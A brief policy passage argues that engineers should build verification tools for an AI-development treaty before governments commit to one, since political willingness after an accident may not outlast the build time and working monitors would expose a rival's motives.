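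The best argument for starting on verification tools before anyone has promised to use them is that governments may not stay willing to sign a treaty for as long as the tools take to build. Suppose that a serious accident makes Washington and Beijing willing to sign, that this willingness lasts a year, and that the tools take three years to build. If engineers start two years before the accident, they will finish just before the willingness fades. If they start on the day of the accident, the governments will have to choose between a shutdown and doing nothing.

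Verification tools would also help governments judge each other's motives. Currently, a government that refuses to slow down can say that it cannot check on its rival. If it still refused after engineers from both countries had tested a working monitor, its rival would have better evidence that it was racing to win rather than out of fear.
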